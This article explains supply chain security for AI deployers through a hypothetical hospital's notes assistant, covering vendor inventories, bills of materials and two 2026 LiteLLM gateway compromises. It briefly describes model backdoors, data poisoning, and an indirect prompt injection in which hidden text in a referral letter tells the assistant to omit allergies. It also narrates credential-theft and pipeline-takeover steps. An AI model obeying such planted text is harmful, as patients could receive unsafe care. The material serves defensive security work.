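# Supply chain security for AI: assessing vendors of data, software, hardware and networks, and buying on security

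## What AI deployers buy and from whom

An AI system's supply chain is all the businesses, people, data and equipment that go into building and running it. Most organisations that use AI make little or none of it themselves. A bank that gives its staff an AI assistant typically rents the model from one company and the computers from another, downloads free software to connect the two, and pays somebody else to prepare the data. Each of these suppliers has its own suppliers. A weakness in any of them can expose the bank's data, change what the assistant does or stop it working. Supply chain security means finding these weaknesses and taking them into account when choosing suppliers.

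A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system, whether it built the system or bought it. A *direct vendor*, or tier-one supplier, has a contract with the deployer. An *indirect vendor* does not. It either supplies one of the deployer's suppliers or is an open-source project whose freely published code ends up in the system. A *supply chain attack* reaches its target through something the target buys, downloads or connects to. In a well-known case from 2020, hackers broke into SolarWinds, whose software many governments and corporations ran, and inserted malicious code into an update. The code entered thousands of networks when their owners installed the update, as standard security advice recommends.

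Indirect vendors are harder to deal with than direct ones. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes how a buyer's visibility, understanding and control shrink with distance along the chain. A deployer can question a direct vendor and write terms into its contract, but it usually has to reach an indirect vendor through the company in between, which may not know the answers either. In the workshop research behind *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 2026), 78 per cent of participants said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The supporting survey had just 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so the figure is a weak measurement. But the workshop drew participants from finance, defence and cybersecurity, where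 people probably know more about their supply chains than most.

### A hospital group and its suppliers

In a hypothetical hospital group, doctors use a clinical-notes assistant. The software records a consultation, fetches the patient's history and uses a large language model to draft a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The group does not own the model. It pays a *model host*, a company that runs the model on its own machines and answers requests over the internet. The requests go through a *gateway*, an open-source program on the group's servers that holds the access keys for the host and forwards each request. The group downloaded the gateway for free and has no contract with its maintainers.

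A database vendor supplies the software that stores the patient records, and its engineers log in remotely to maintain it. A labelling firm employs people to read sample notes and mark the mistakes in them. The group uses those labels to tune a small model, also a free download, that checks every draft for missing allergies and wrong doses. The checking model runs on accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic that AI needs) rented from a cloud company. A network supplier provides and manages the equipment that connects the hospitals to one another and to the internet.

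The host, the database vendor, the labelling firm, the cloud company and the network supplier are direct vendors. The gateway project and the publisher of the small model are indirect ones, although the gateway's code is closer to the patients' data than much of what the group pays for. The group may never have heard of some companies further up the supply chain, such as the maker of the accelerators or a subcontractor of the labelling firm.

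### Data, model, application, infrastructure

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, divides the chain into four parts: data, model, application and infrastructure. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre prefer five layers, which separate chips from computing platforms and group data, algorithm and model into an "AI core". The four-part version is handier for buyers because each part corresponds fairly well to a kind of supplier, whether commercial or open source.

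The table places the hospital's main suppliers in that scheme. It lists what each could do if it turned dishonest or an attacker took it over, regardless of what its contract permits.

| Supplier | Part | Can read | Can change | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Data | The sample notes that the hospital sends | The labels, and so what the checking model learns | Only the flow of new labels |
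| Database vendor | Data | Every patient record | Any entry in a record | The patient history behind each draft |
| Model host | Model | Every request and every draft | The model, without notice | All drafting |
| Gateway project | Application | Nothing in normal use; all requests, drafts and keys if a release contains malicious code | Requests and drafts, on the same condition | All drafting, on the same condition |
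| Cloud company | Infrastructure | Data on the rented machines, unless special hardware protects it | The checking model and its results | The checking of drafts |
| Network supplier | Infrastructure | Who connects to whom, and any unencrypted traffic | Where traffic goes | The links between sites and to the model host |

*Data* includes the text a model learns from and whatever the system looks up while it works. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a store of documents, picks the passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the user's request. In the hospital, that store is the records database, so the database vendor influences every draft, though it may not think of itself as an AI supplier.

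Deployers get a *model* either as a service or as a file, and the supplier's powers differ greatly between the two. The host of a service can read what users send, such as a patient's messages. Encryption protects the data in transit, but models generally need unencrypted data to operate, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. A host can also change the service's configuration without telling customers, who may be unable to detect it. The publisher of a downloaded model ordinarily sees none of the deployer's data and cannot withdraw copies people already have, but anything the publisher built into the file comes with the download.

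The *application* is the software around the model: the screen the doctor sees, the filters that block unsuitable requests and answers, the gateway, and the libraries they all rely on. These components often have access to the model's inputs and outputs. The gateway's entry in the table looks odd because its maintainers see no patient data, since the program runs on the hospital's own machines, yet anyone who gets malicious code into a release gains access to everything that passes through it. Attackers have already compromised LiteLLM, a gateway of this kind. An attacker who controlled a filter could also let harmful requests through for chosen users while the filter worked normally for everyone else, including whoever tests it.

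*Infrastructure* means chips, servers, cloud platforms and networks. The hosting arrangement determines how much power the suppliers have. A deployer that hosts everything in its own building controls the whole stack, but it must check all the hardware and software itself, which takes money and expertise that many hospitals lack. A deployer that rents machines still sets up the operating system and the access rules, while the cloud company looks after the physical equipment. With a fully managed service, the deployer controls little beyond who may log in and which data it sends. Cloud companies and model hosts tend to serve many customers from the same equipment, so if the separation between customers fails, one customer's data can leak to another.

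### How AI differs from ordinary software

Given the source code and enough time, a programmer can read ordinary software and find the line that does the damage. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from its *weights*, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. What the model has learned is spread across those numbers, so no reviewer can read them like code.

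This makes tampering easier to hide. Changing a few weights may have no noticeable effect, while changing a few more may alter the model's behaviour drastically. An attacker can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that produces bad behaviour only when it appears in the input. For example, the hospital's checking model might catch every wrong dose in testing but overlook overdoses of one drug whenever the note contains a certain phrase. Testers would find the fault only if they happened to use that phrase. The usual test for a genuine download is a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. It can confirm that the file matches what the publisher released, but it cannot reveal changes made before publication. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes this limit for datasets, and it applies to models too.

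The other difference is that data can act as an attack. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants training examples that teach the model something false or harmful. This doesn't require a break-in, because the attacker can post the examples on public web pages and wait for the programs that gather training text to collect them. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads while in use. A language model receives its instructions and its reference material as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an order. For example, a referral letter might contain a line telling the assistant to leave out the patient's allergies, in white type on a white background so that the doctor doesn't see it. Older software has comparable flaws, but programmers have reliable ways to mark an input as data, and nobody yet has a dependable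 equivalent for language models.

A buyer therefore needs to scrutinise more than the companies that supply code. The labelling firm can change what the checking model does even though it writes no software for the hospital, and any clinic that sends in letters can also change it slightly.

AI deployers still face the older supply chain problems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance backed by agencies in seven other countries, treats most risks to AI hardware and infrastructure as the same ones that conventional systems face, and it lists lookalike package names among the threats to AI software. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library so that it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware, which a deployer checking only for poisoned weights would have missed.

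### Theft, tampering and loss of supply

Security specialists speak of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The corresponding harms are theft of information, tampering and loss of supply. Distinguishing them is useful because a defence against one may not protect against another.

Theft is the most familiar threat. Boyens and colleagues give the example of a chain of stores that suffered a massive data breach through its heating and air-conditioning contractor, which had access to the chain's data-sharing portal. That contractor would fit nowhere in the four-part scheme, so the scheme is better treated as a way to sort AI suppliers than as a full list of who can get in. AI also makes theft possible without a break-in, because someone who can only query a model can sometimes extract pieces of its training data. If the hospital tuned a model on real notes and then shared the model,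 it might also be sharing some of the notes.

Tampering is any unauthorised change to data, a model, software or equipment. SolarWinds, the backdoor and the doctored letter are all examples. Tampering is arguably the worst of the three for a clinical system, because a draft that omits an allergy looks just like a draft for a patient who has none.

A loss of supply is at least easy to notice. If the model host goes down, the doctors know within minutes and go back to typing. But the cause may be a distant supplier. Boyens and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that cannot get critical components because ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has struck a supplier three tiers down. Supply can also fail without an attacker. The *C-SCRM Fact Sheet* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts poor quality and natural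 disasters among supply chain threats, alongside hostile acts such as tampering and counterfeiting.

These defences can conflict. Boyens and colleagues recommend multiple sources of supply so that a service can survive a supplier's failure, and a contract with a second model host would keep the notes assistant running when the first host fails. But if the hospital sends live requests to both hosts, two companies receive its patients' notes instead of one. Whether the backup justifies this extra exposure depends on how badly the hospital needs the assistant, and for a tool that saves typing, it may well not.

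### The NIST vocabulary

Buyers and suppliers take much of their language for supply chain security from NIST. NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-161, by Boyens and colleagues, explains how an organisation should manage security risks from its suppliers, from company-wide policy down to a single system. It works alongside SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of *controls*, which are safeguards that an organisation puts in place and can show to an assessor. The catalogue's SR family covers supply chain risk. It runs from SR-1 to SR-12 and has 27 items, including enhancements, which are optional additions to a control. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the family's text in *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)*.

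A few of the SR controls matter most to a deployer. SR-3(3) requires main contractors to pass their security terms on to subcontractors, which is called *flow-down*. SR-4 calls for records of *provenance*, meaning where a component came from and what has happened to it since. SR-6 covers supplier reviews, SR-8 covers agreements to give notice of a compromise, and SR-11 covers counterfeit parts. SP 800-161 adds SR-13, an inventory of direct vendors that records what each one supplies, which systems use it and how critical it is. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses the same headings for SR-1 to SR-12.

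Private organisations such as hospital groups can adopt SP 800-161 voluntarily, but many of the SR controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. SR-6, for instance, requires supplier reviews at a frequency the organisation chooses, so a hospital that wrote "every ten years" would meet the wording.

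## Tracing suppliers and ranking them by importance

A deployer can only check suppliers it knows about, so it first needs a list of them. SR-13, the inventory control from Boyens and colleagues, requires four entries for each direct vendor: an identifier for the contract or purchase order, what the vendor supplies, the systems that use it, and a criticality level based on how important those systems are.

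Because the control covers only direct vendors, a list that followed it exactly would omit the hospital group's gateway project and the publisher of its checking model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies that expect attacks from the most capable governments, reproduces the control but extends it to all suppliers. It also includes checks on the vendors' own suppliers and on the companies that supply those. Few hospitals could afford these checks, but any deployer can add a line to its list for each free program and downloaded model it runs.

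### Building the inventory

Payment records are the easiest place to start, because nearly every direct vendor sends invoices. The purchasing department can match each invoice to a contract, and the people who run each system can say which vendors it relies on. Payment records miss free software, trial accounts and anything staff sign up for themselves. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, note that employees may use AI to summarise emails and meetings without their employer's knowledge. AI can also arrive in an update to software the deployer already has. In their example, the keyboard on a tablet for medical records starts using AI to predict words, and the person typing may not notice. The deployer therefore has to ask vendors about AI again after major updates.

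The deployer next goes through each system and asks who fills each role in it, using Sheh and Geappen's list of roles. For data, the deployer asks who created it, who gathered it into a collection, who stores it and who uses it. A model has creators, hosts and users. Programs and infrastructure have developers, integrators (who assemble the parts), hosts and users. The hospital group would find a gap at the labelling firm. It knows who creates the labels, but it may not know who stores the sample notes while the labellers read them. If the firm uses another company's labelling website, that company holds patient data and belongs on the list of suppliers.

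Buyers can answer some of these questions using subprocessor lists. A *subprocessor* is a company that a vendor brings in to handle its customers' personal data. European data protection law requires the vendor to get the customer's permission for this, and many vendors publish a list and announce changes to it. The model host's list might include the cloud companies that rent it machines and the firm that runs its support desk. It would not include suppliers that never handle personal data, such as chip makers and developers of open-source libraries.

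Engineers can check what vendors and staff report by comparing the inventory with network logs. Firewalls and name-lookup servers can record which outside addresses the deployer's machines contact. If the gateway sends data to an analytics company that nobody mentioned, the connection appears in the log. The log covers only direct connections, so it shows the gateway contacting the model host but not where the host sends the request next. Many companies also receive traffic through large shared delivery networks, so an address may identify the delivery network rather than the company.

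Past that point the deployer depends on what suppliers disclose. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated vendor inventories, and that vendors do not report AI-specific risks such as training data leaks. The inventory should at least mark what the deployer could not find out, with an entry such as "labelling firm's storage provider: unknown, asked in March". If the entry is left blank, readers may assume that no such provider exists and have no reason to ask again.

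### Bills of materials for software

To find out what is inside a vendor's product, the deployer needs a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the product's components. The two common formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM) are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit.

The latest official guidance on their contents is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote it with agencies from 13 other countries. It sets out 17 fields. Nine describe the list itself, including who made it, when and with what tool. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, licence, identifiers for looking it up in databases, relationship to other components, hash (the kind of checksum described earlier) and the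 algorithm that produced the hash.

An SBOM is most useful when somebody discovers a flaw in a popular library. Engineers can search their SBOMs for the library instead of asking every vendor whether it is affected. If the library isn't there, they should be safe from this flaw, but only if the lists are complete. The 2021 guidance asked for top-level dependencies, the packages that a program uses directly. The new version also covers *transitive dependencies*, the packages included because another package needs them. The author of the list should state whether any missing information is unknown or withheld.

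Buyers still have no standard way to confirm that a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists every component, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered the list since its author signed it, but an author can sign an incomplete list. CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to look for unlisted components.

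The list can also omit the tools used to build the product, because CISA defines a dependency as something the software needs to operate. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces the early 2026 attack on the LiteLLM gateway to a compromised dependency in its *build pipeline*, the automated systems that test, package and publish software. An accurate SBOM for LiteLLM might not have listed that dependency.

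Online services are harder to document because the vendor may change the software too often for either side to handle a new list each time. One solution is to take automated snapshots. According to TechInformed, US federal agencies may now require vendors by contract to provide a current SBOM on request, and for cloud platforms the request should cover the software running in production. The hospital group could ask its model host for the same term, though a large host might refuse a customer of that size.

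### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. SPDX and CycloneDX now have fields for a model's training data, origin, licence and integrity, but Sheh and Geappen point out that neither format focuses on the model's performance or intended use. Buyers can sometimes find that information in a *model card*, a description that developers publish with a model.

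CISA's July guidance adds no fields for AI but refers readers to a document from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which proposed 50 in May. They fall into seven groups: the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Suppliers don't have to fill them in. If they did, the hospital group would learn who hosts the notes assistant's model, because the data-flow field covers outside services that a system calls. It could also learn which firm did the labelling for the checking model, because the field for a dataset's origin includes labelling. The working group considered but left out a field for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help a deployer judge the damage a compromised AI agent could do.

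A model's entry includes a hash, which identifies the file but doesn't show how the model was trained. These documents also describe each component separately without connecting it to the others, which is a bigger problem for tracing. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse, and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. No software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could generate a list of them automatically.

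An AI bill of materials also doesn't record the connections between the parts of a running system. A retrieval system typically indexes its documents with an *embedding model*, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning. The index works properly only with the model that built it. If the database vendor replaced that model and kept the old index, the notes assistant would fetch less relevant history without any error message. The bill of materials might list both parts correctly without showing that they no longer match.

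### How much software an AI system can contain

Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, measured the software in a typical open-source AI stack. They listed the jobs involved in running an AI system, from collecting data to serving answers, and had a language model suggest projects for each. They kept a project only if a first-hand source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, confirmed that somebody used it in production. The resulting stack had 48 projects and covered every job. They then picked a released version of each project and used package managers, the programs that fetch libraries, to work out what it depends on.

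The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and following the chain further gives 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. The packages that come with the projects a deployer chooses contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

There may be no real deployer that runs this exact stack. The hospital group does very little training and would need far fewer than 48 projects. In other ways the count is too low, because the researchers did not trace transitive dependencies for software in C and C++, and their map of connections omits things that package managers can't see, such as the drivers that accelerators need. The number of packages also differs from the number of suppliers, since one maintainer may publish dozens of packages. The study is good evidence that nobody could review such a stack by hand, but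 it is a poor guide to how many suppliers a particular deployer has.

A rough calculation shows what so many packages could mean for risk. Suppose that each of the 11,508 has a 0.01 per cent chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one compromise is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^11508 ≈ 0.68

That is about 68 per cent. The 0.01 per cent rate is only illustrative; at a tenth of that rate, the answer falls to about 11 per cent.

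Assuming that packages are compromised independently is also unrealistic. They share maintainers, build systems and registries, so one stolen password can compromise many at once. Suppose instead that packages come in blocks of 100 that are always compromised together, and that each block has a 0.01 per cent chance of compromise in a year. The chance of any compromise that year drops to about 1 per cent, but each compromise now affects 100 packages. The average number of compromised packages stays the same, at slightly more than one a year. Even then, the deployer is harmed only if it installs a bad version.

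### Ranking the suppliers

No deployer can examine every supplier with equal care. To decide which ones to examine most closely, it can ask how much harm each could do if compromised, what each has access to, and how hard each would be to replace.

SR-13's criticality level is not enough for this, because it is based on the system's importance. The hospitals could manage without the notes assistant, so its gateway would get a low level despite all the patient data that passes through it.

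The table ranks the hospital group's suppliers by harm, then access, then difficulty of replacement. The grades and times are assumptions for the example.

| Rank | Supplier | Harm if compromised | Access | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database vendor | High: all records leak, or false entries reach every ward | High: remote logins to the records | Slow: a year or more |
| 2 | Model host | High: notes leak, or drafts mislead doctors | High: every request and draft | Moderate: weeks of retesting |
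| 3 | Gateway project | High: as for the host, plus stolen access keys | High, if a release contains malicious code | Quick: days |
| 4 | Network supplier | High: hospitals lose their link to the records | Medium: traffic routes and anything unencrypted | Slow: months |
| 5 | Cloud company | Medium: drafts leak, or checks fail | High: every draft that the model checks | Moderate: weeks |
| 6 | Labelling firm | Medium: samples leak, or bad labels weaken the checks | Medium: sample notes only | Moderate: weeks |
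| 7 | Publisher of the small model | Medium: a backdoor hides wrong doses | Low: no patient data | Moderate: weeks to tune another |

Ease of replacement comes last because it helps mainly when supply is lost. The group could install a different gateway within days, but that would not undo a theft of notes. Simply adding up three scores would rank the gateway lower because it is easy to replace, which is a bad reason to inspect it less.

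The middle of the order is debatable. A hospital that worried more about privacy than outages could reasonably put the cloud company above the network supplier. The ranking also depends on what the system does. If the group later let the assistant send prescriptions to the pharmacy, the host and the gateway could do much more damage, even if neither had changed. The ranking only determines how closely to check a supplier, and choosing between bidders requires a separate scoring method.

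### When suppliers share a supplier

Ranking suppliers one by one can hide a company that several of them rely on. If the hospital group's backup model host rented machines from the same cloud company as the first host, an outage there would stop both. The inventory therefore needs to record each vendor's main suppliers, so that someone can search it for names that recur.

Sometimes the deployer finds a dependency it can't do much about. Sheh and Geappen cite research showing that Nvidia's chips have few alternatives because so much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that Nvidia relies on one manufacturer, TSMC. Thiergart and colleagues ask for several sources of critical components where feasible, and for other protections where the market offers no choice.

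*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) models what could happen when many banks share AI vendors. The simulation has 60 vendors and 220 banks, all invented. The average bank uses about 11 vendors, and the most connected vendor serves 194 banks. Each run starts with one or more compromised vendors. At every step, a compromised vendor has a 10 per cent chance of compromising each vendor with which it shares a customer, and an 18 per cent chance of recovering. Banks that use compromised vendors gradually become impaired. A badly impaired bank passes losses to other banks through their financial ties, and a bank defaults when the losses it receives exceed 94 per cent of its regulatory capital.

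| Vendors compromised at the start | Banks impaired at the peak (mean) | Loss, US$ billion (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| One of high criticality | 128 | 1,612 |
| One of high criticality, with patches taking twice as long | 152 | 2,342 |
| Two of the five most critical | 187 | 3,021 |
| One of medium criticality | 71 | 194 |
| One of low criticality | 12 | 0 |
| Ten of low criticality | 27 | About 0 |

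Losses rise faster than criticality in these results. The high-criticality vendors score about 3.1 times as high as the medium ones on Leytes's scale, but compromising them causes losses 8.3 times as large. Leytes attributes this to the large banks among their customers, whose failures spread to other banks.

The dollar figures deserve little weight, and Leytes warns against reading them as forecasts. The data are synthetic, and the infection rule makes it very easy for an attack to spread. A typical vendor shares a customer with 41 others, so at the start of an outbreak it would infect about 0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18, or 23, of them before recovering. Leytes acknowledges that real attackers need more than a common customer, such as shared code or a shared login system, to get from one vendor to another. The model also treats theft, tampering and outages as the same impairment, although a bank can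 keep operating after a theft.

The contrast between one major vendor and ten minor ones is probably more reliable, since it depends heavily on how many banks each vendor serves. It gives regulators a reason to watch the vendors that serve the most banks. An individual deployer should be more careful about relying on it, because the model measures harm to the whole banking system. A vendor with a single customer would appear to matter little in these results, even if it held all of that customer's records.

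## Software packages and the systems that build them

Anyone who installs a software package relies on the people who wrote the code and on the build pipeline that turned it into a download. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, each time through a build pipeline. The company behind LiteLLM has described both attacks in detail, so we can check the standard defences against them. We will therefore assume that the hospital group's gateway is LiteLLM.

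The group could get LiteLLM as a package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public registry where Python programmers publish and download packages. LiteLLM also comes as a Docker image, a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run.

### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

The March attack started at a different project, Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically on every new version. Attackers stole a privileged access token from Trivy's release system. The Trivy team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some.

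According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, a group called TeamPCP used its remaining access on 19 March to release a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. A *tag* is a label that points to one state of the code, and whoever controls the project can point it at something else. The malware copied the keys and passwords it found in each pipeline and then let the normal scan run, so users saw nothing wrong.

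LiteLLM's pipeline ran the malicious Trivy scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons this was so damaging. The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to install. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They apparently used the stolen credentials to upload directly, without changing LiteLLM's source code. Both versions searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if no program loaded LiteLLM.

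Published accounts disagree about the date of the attack and how long the package was exposed. A few give the date as 27 March, which is actually when TeamPCP compromised a different package, Telnyx, used for telephone services, as Datadog makes clear. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) at about three hours. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the package registry, gives the best figure, 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked the package. The first user report took 1 hour 19 minutes to arrive, which rules out the 40-minute figure. A deployer searching its logs should use the wider window that LiteLLM recommends, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

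Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. Estimates of the number of organisations exposed range from over 2,100 to over 2,500. The higher estimate is from the security company CloudSEK, which also estimated that the attack reached 430,000 pipelines. CloudSEK describes its figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The estimates cover organisations that may have installed the malware, and far fewer, including the training-data company Mercor, have confirmed a loss.

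### October 2026: malware from the official pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March. Dholakia lists the changes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*: isolated environments for scans and tests, a separate code repository for releases, no permanent PyPI credentials, signed Docker images, and Docker release tags that nobody can move. In October an attacker published malware through the new pipeline.

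Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key went into one of the company's public repositories. The team soon removed the file but never revoked the key, which opened an experimental tool that AI agents used to propose code changes. The tool held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and copy the token, which gave full control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor login, so it asked for no further proof of identity.

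The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. Next, the attacker set out to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked that change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this requirement that week to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

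The pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. PyPI froze it at 13:23. The Docker images stayed available until 14:20, because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access. Cornelißen (2026) describes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* how the malware also took the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. At the hospital group, that would include the key to its account with the model host.

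According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

The repairs closed the route the attackers took in March, since there was no longer a permanent PyPI credential to steal, but they left an owner account that could override everything else. They also did not address a failure common to both attacks. Trivy's team in March and LiteLLM's team in May each knew that a credential had leaked but did not finish revoking it.

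### Defences that a deployer controls

*Pinning* means telling the installer to fetch a specific version instead of the newest. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs in March were unpinned. At its normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, LiteLLM would get about 258,000 in 2 hours 32 minutes, and the 119,000 malicious downloads are 46 per cent of that. Deployers who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were users of the official Docker image, because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it.

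Docker users were not protected in October, because the image itself contained the malware. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) lists four affected tags, including "latest" and "main-stable". A cautious engineer might well have chosen "main-stable", but that tag can be moved to a different image, like the tags that TeamPCP redirected at Trivy. Pinning the image's hash is safer because nobody can point a hash at a different file.

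For Python packages, a *lock file* records the version and hash of every package, including transitive dependencies. LiteLLM can be a transitive dependency, for example of a tool for building AI agents. PyPI warns that the output of the common command `pip freeze` is not a lock file, because it lists versions without hashes.

The October malware drew about 470 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 in March. More users may have been pinning versions by October, but the counts come from different organisations and LiteLLM's overall traffic may have changed.

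Pinning protects a deployer only until it upgrades. An engineer who moved to 1.107.0 on the morning of 21 October and recorded its hash would have pinned the malware. A *dependency cooldown* guards against this by making the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. That would have kept out all three malicious versions of LiteLLM, since PyPI blocked each in under three hours. The same rule in LiteLLM's own pipeline would probably have kept out the malicious Trivy.

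A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, exempt security updates from the wait by default, and a deployer should generally keep that setting. The bigger weakness is that a cooldown only helps if somebody else finds the malware in time. In March, according to Snyk, a bug exposed the malware by using up all the memory on one user's machine. More careful attackers could stay hidden longer, as those who compromised SolarWinds did for months. If everyone waited three days, fewer users would be running new releases and discovery might take longer. But security companies scan new uploads without deploying them, so the wait would still have some value.

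Official warnings came too late to prevent infections in March. The advisory that Openwall (2026) reproduces appeared at 16:15 UTC, about three hours after PyPI had blocked the package. At 13:03 UTC, FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded that somebody using the owner's account had closed the public warning on the project's GitHub page, and that hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. After such an alarm, a deployer should also look for news outside the project.

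The third defence is to limit what the gateway can reach. The hospital group's gateway needs to contact little besides the model host and a few hospital systems. If a firewall had blocked all other connections, the malware could still have read the gateway's secrets, but it could not have sent them to the lookalike address in either attack. The group can also keep unrelated cloud credentials off the gateway's machine and set a spending limit on its key to the model host.

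These limits are worth having even if no supplier is ever compromised. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or needed no login. She also found flaws that let an intruder run code on the gateway's machine with full administrative rights and steal cloud credentials.

Engineers' laptops and build servers also install LiteLLM, but a firewall protects them less because they need to reach much of the internet. A firewall also wouldn't stop a malicious gateway from changing the doctors' drafts over its allowed connections, though neither attack did this.

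### Defences that depend on the supplier

A supplier can stop keeping permanent publishing credentials by using a system such as PyPI's Trusted Publishing. The project registers its release workflow with PyPI, the build service confirms that a request comes from that workflow, and PyPI issues a credential that soon expires. If LiteLLM had used this in March, the attackers would have had no permanent PyPI token to steal. A malicious scanner running inside the release job might still have obtained a short-lived credential and used it at once, so the scanner also has to run outside that job.

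That is the purpose of *isolated builds*, in which each step has its own environment and only the secrets it needs. In March, isolation alone would have kept the publishing credentials away from Trivy. LiteLLM had both measures by October, but they made no difference. The attacker had taken over the release workflow, so PyPI issued the credential as usual, and the owner's token worked in every repository, including the release repository.

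A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of where and how a file was built, and from what inputs. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets a build job sign its output without storing a permanent key. The job proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. The job then signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Anyone can later check which project's workflow produced the file.

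Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a scale for grading builds. At level 1, the supplier provides provenance, which may be unsigned. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the project's build steps, so a malicious step can't forge the provenance.

Checking for an attestation could have exposed the March versions, because the attackers uploaded them without going through LiteLLM's workflow. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, which produces PyPI's attestations, only after the attack, so a missing attestation would not have seemed suspicious at the time. The check also protects only deployers who refuse to install a package without an attestation.

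In October the official pipeline signed the malware, so it would have passed a signature check. An attestation could have helped if it had named the malicious repository and the deployer had compared that name with the real repository's name. But an attestation may name only the release workflow, which was genuine, and even SLSA level 3 doesn't require a complete list of inputs. Since November LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, which removes one thing an attacker could steal but would not have stopped the October release.

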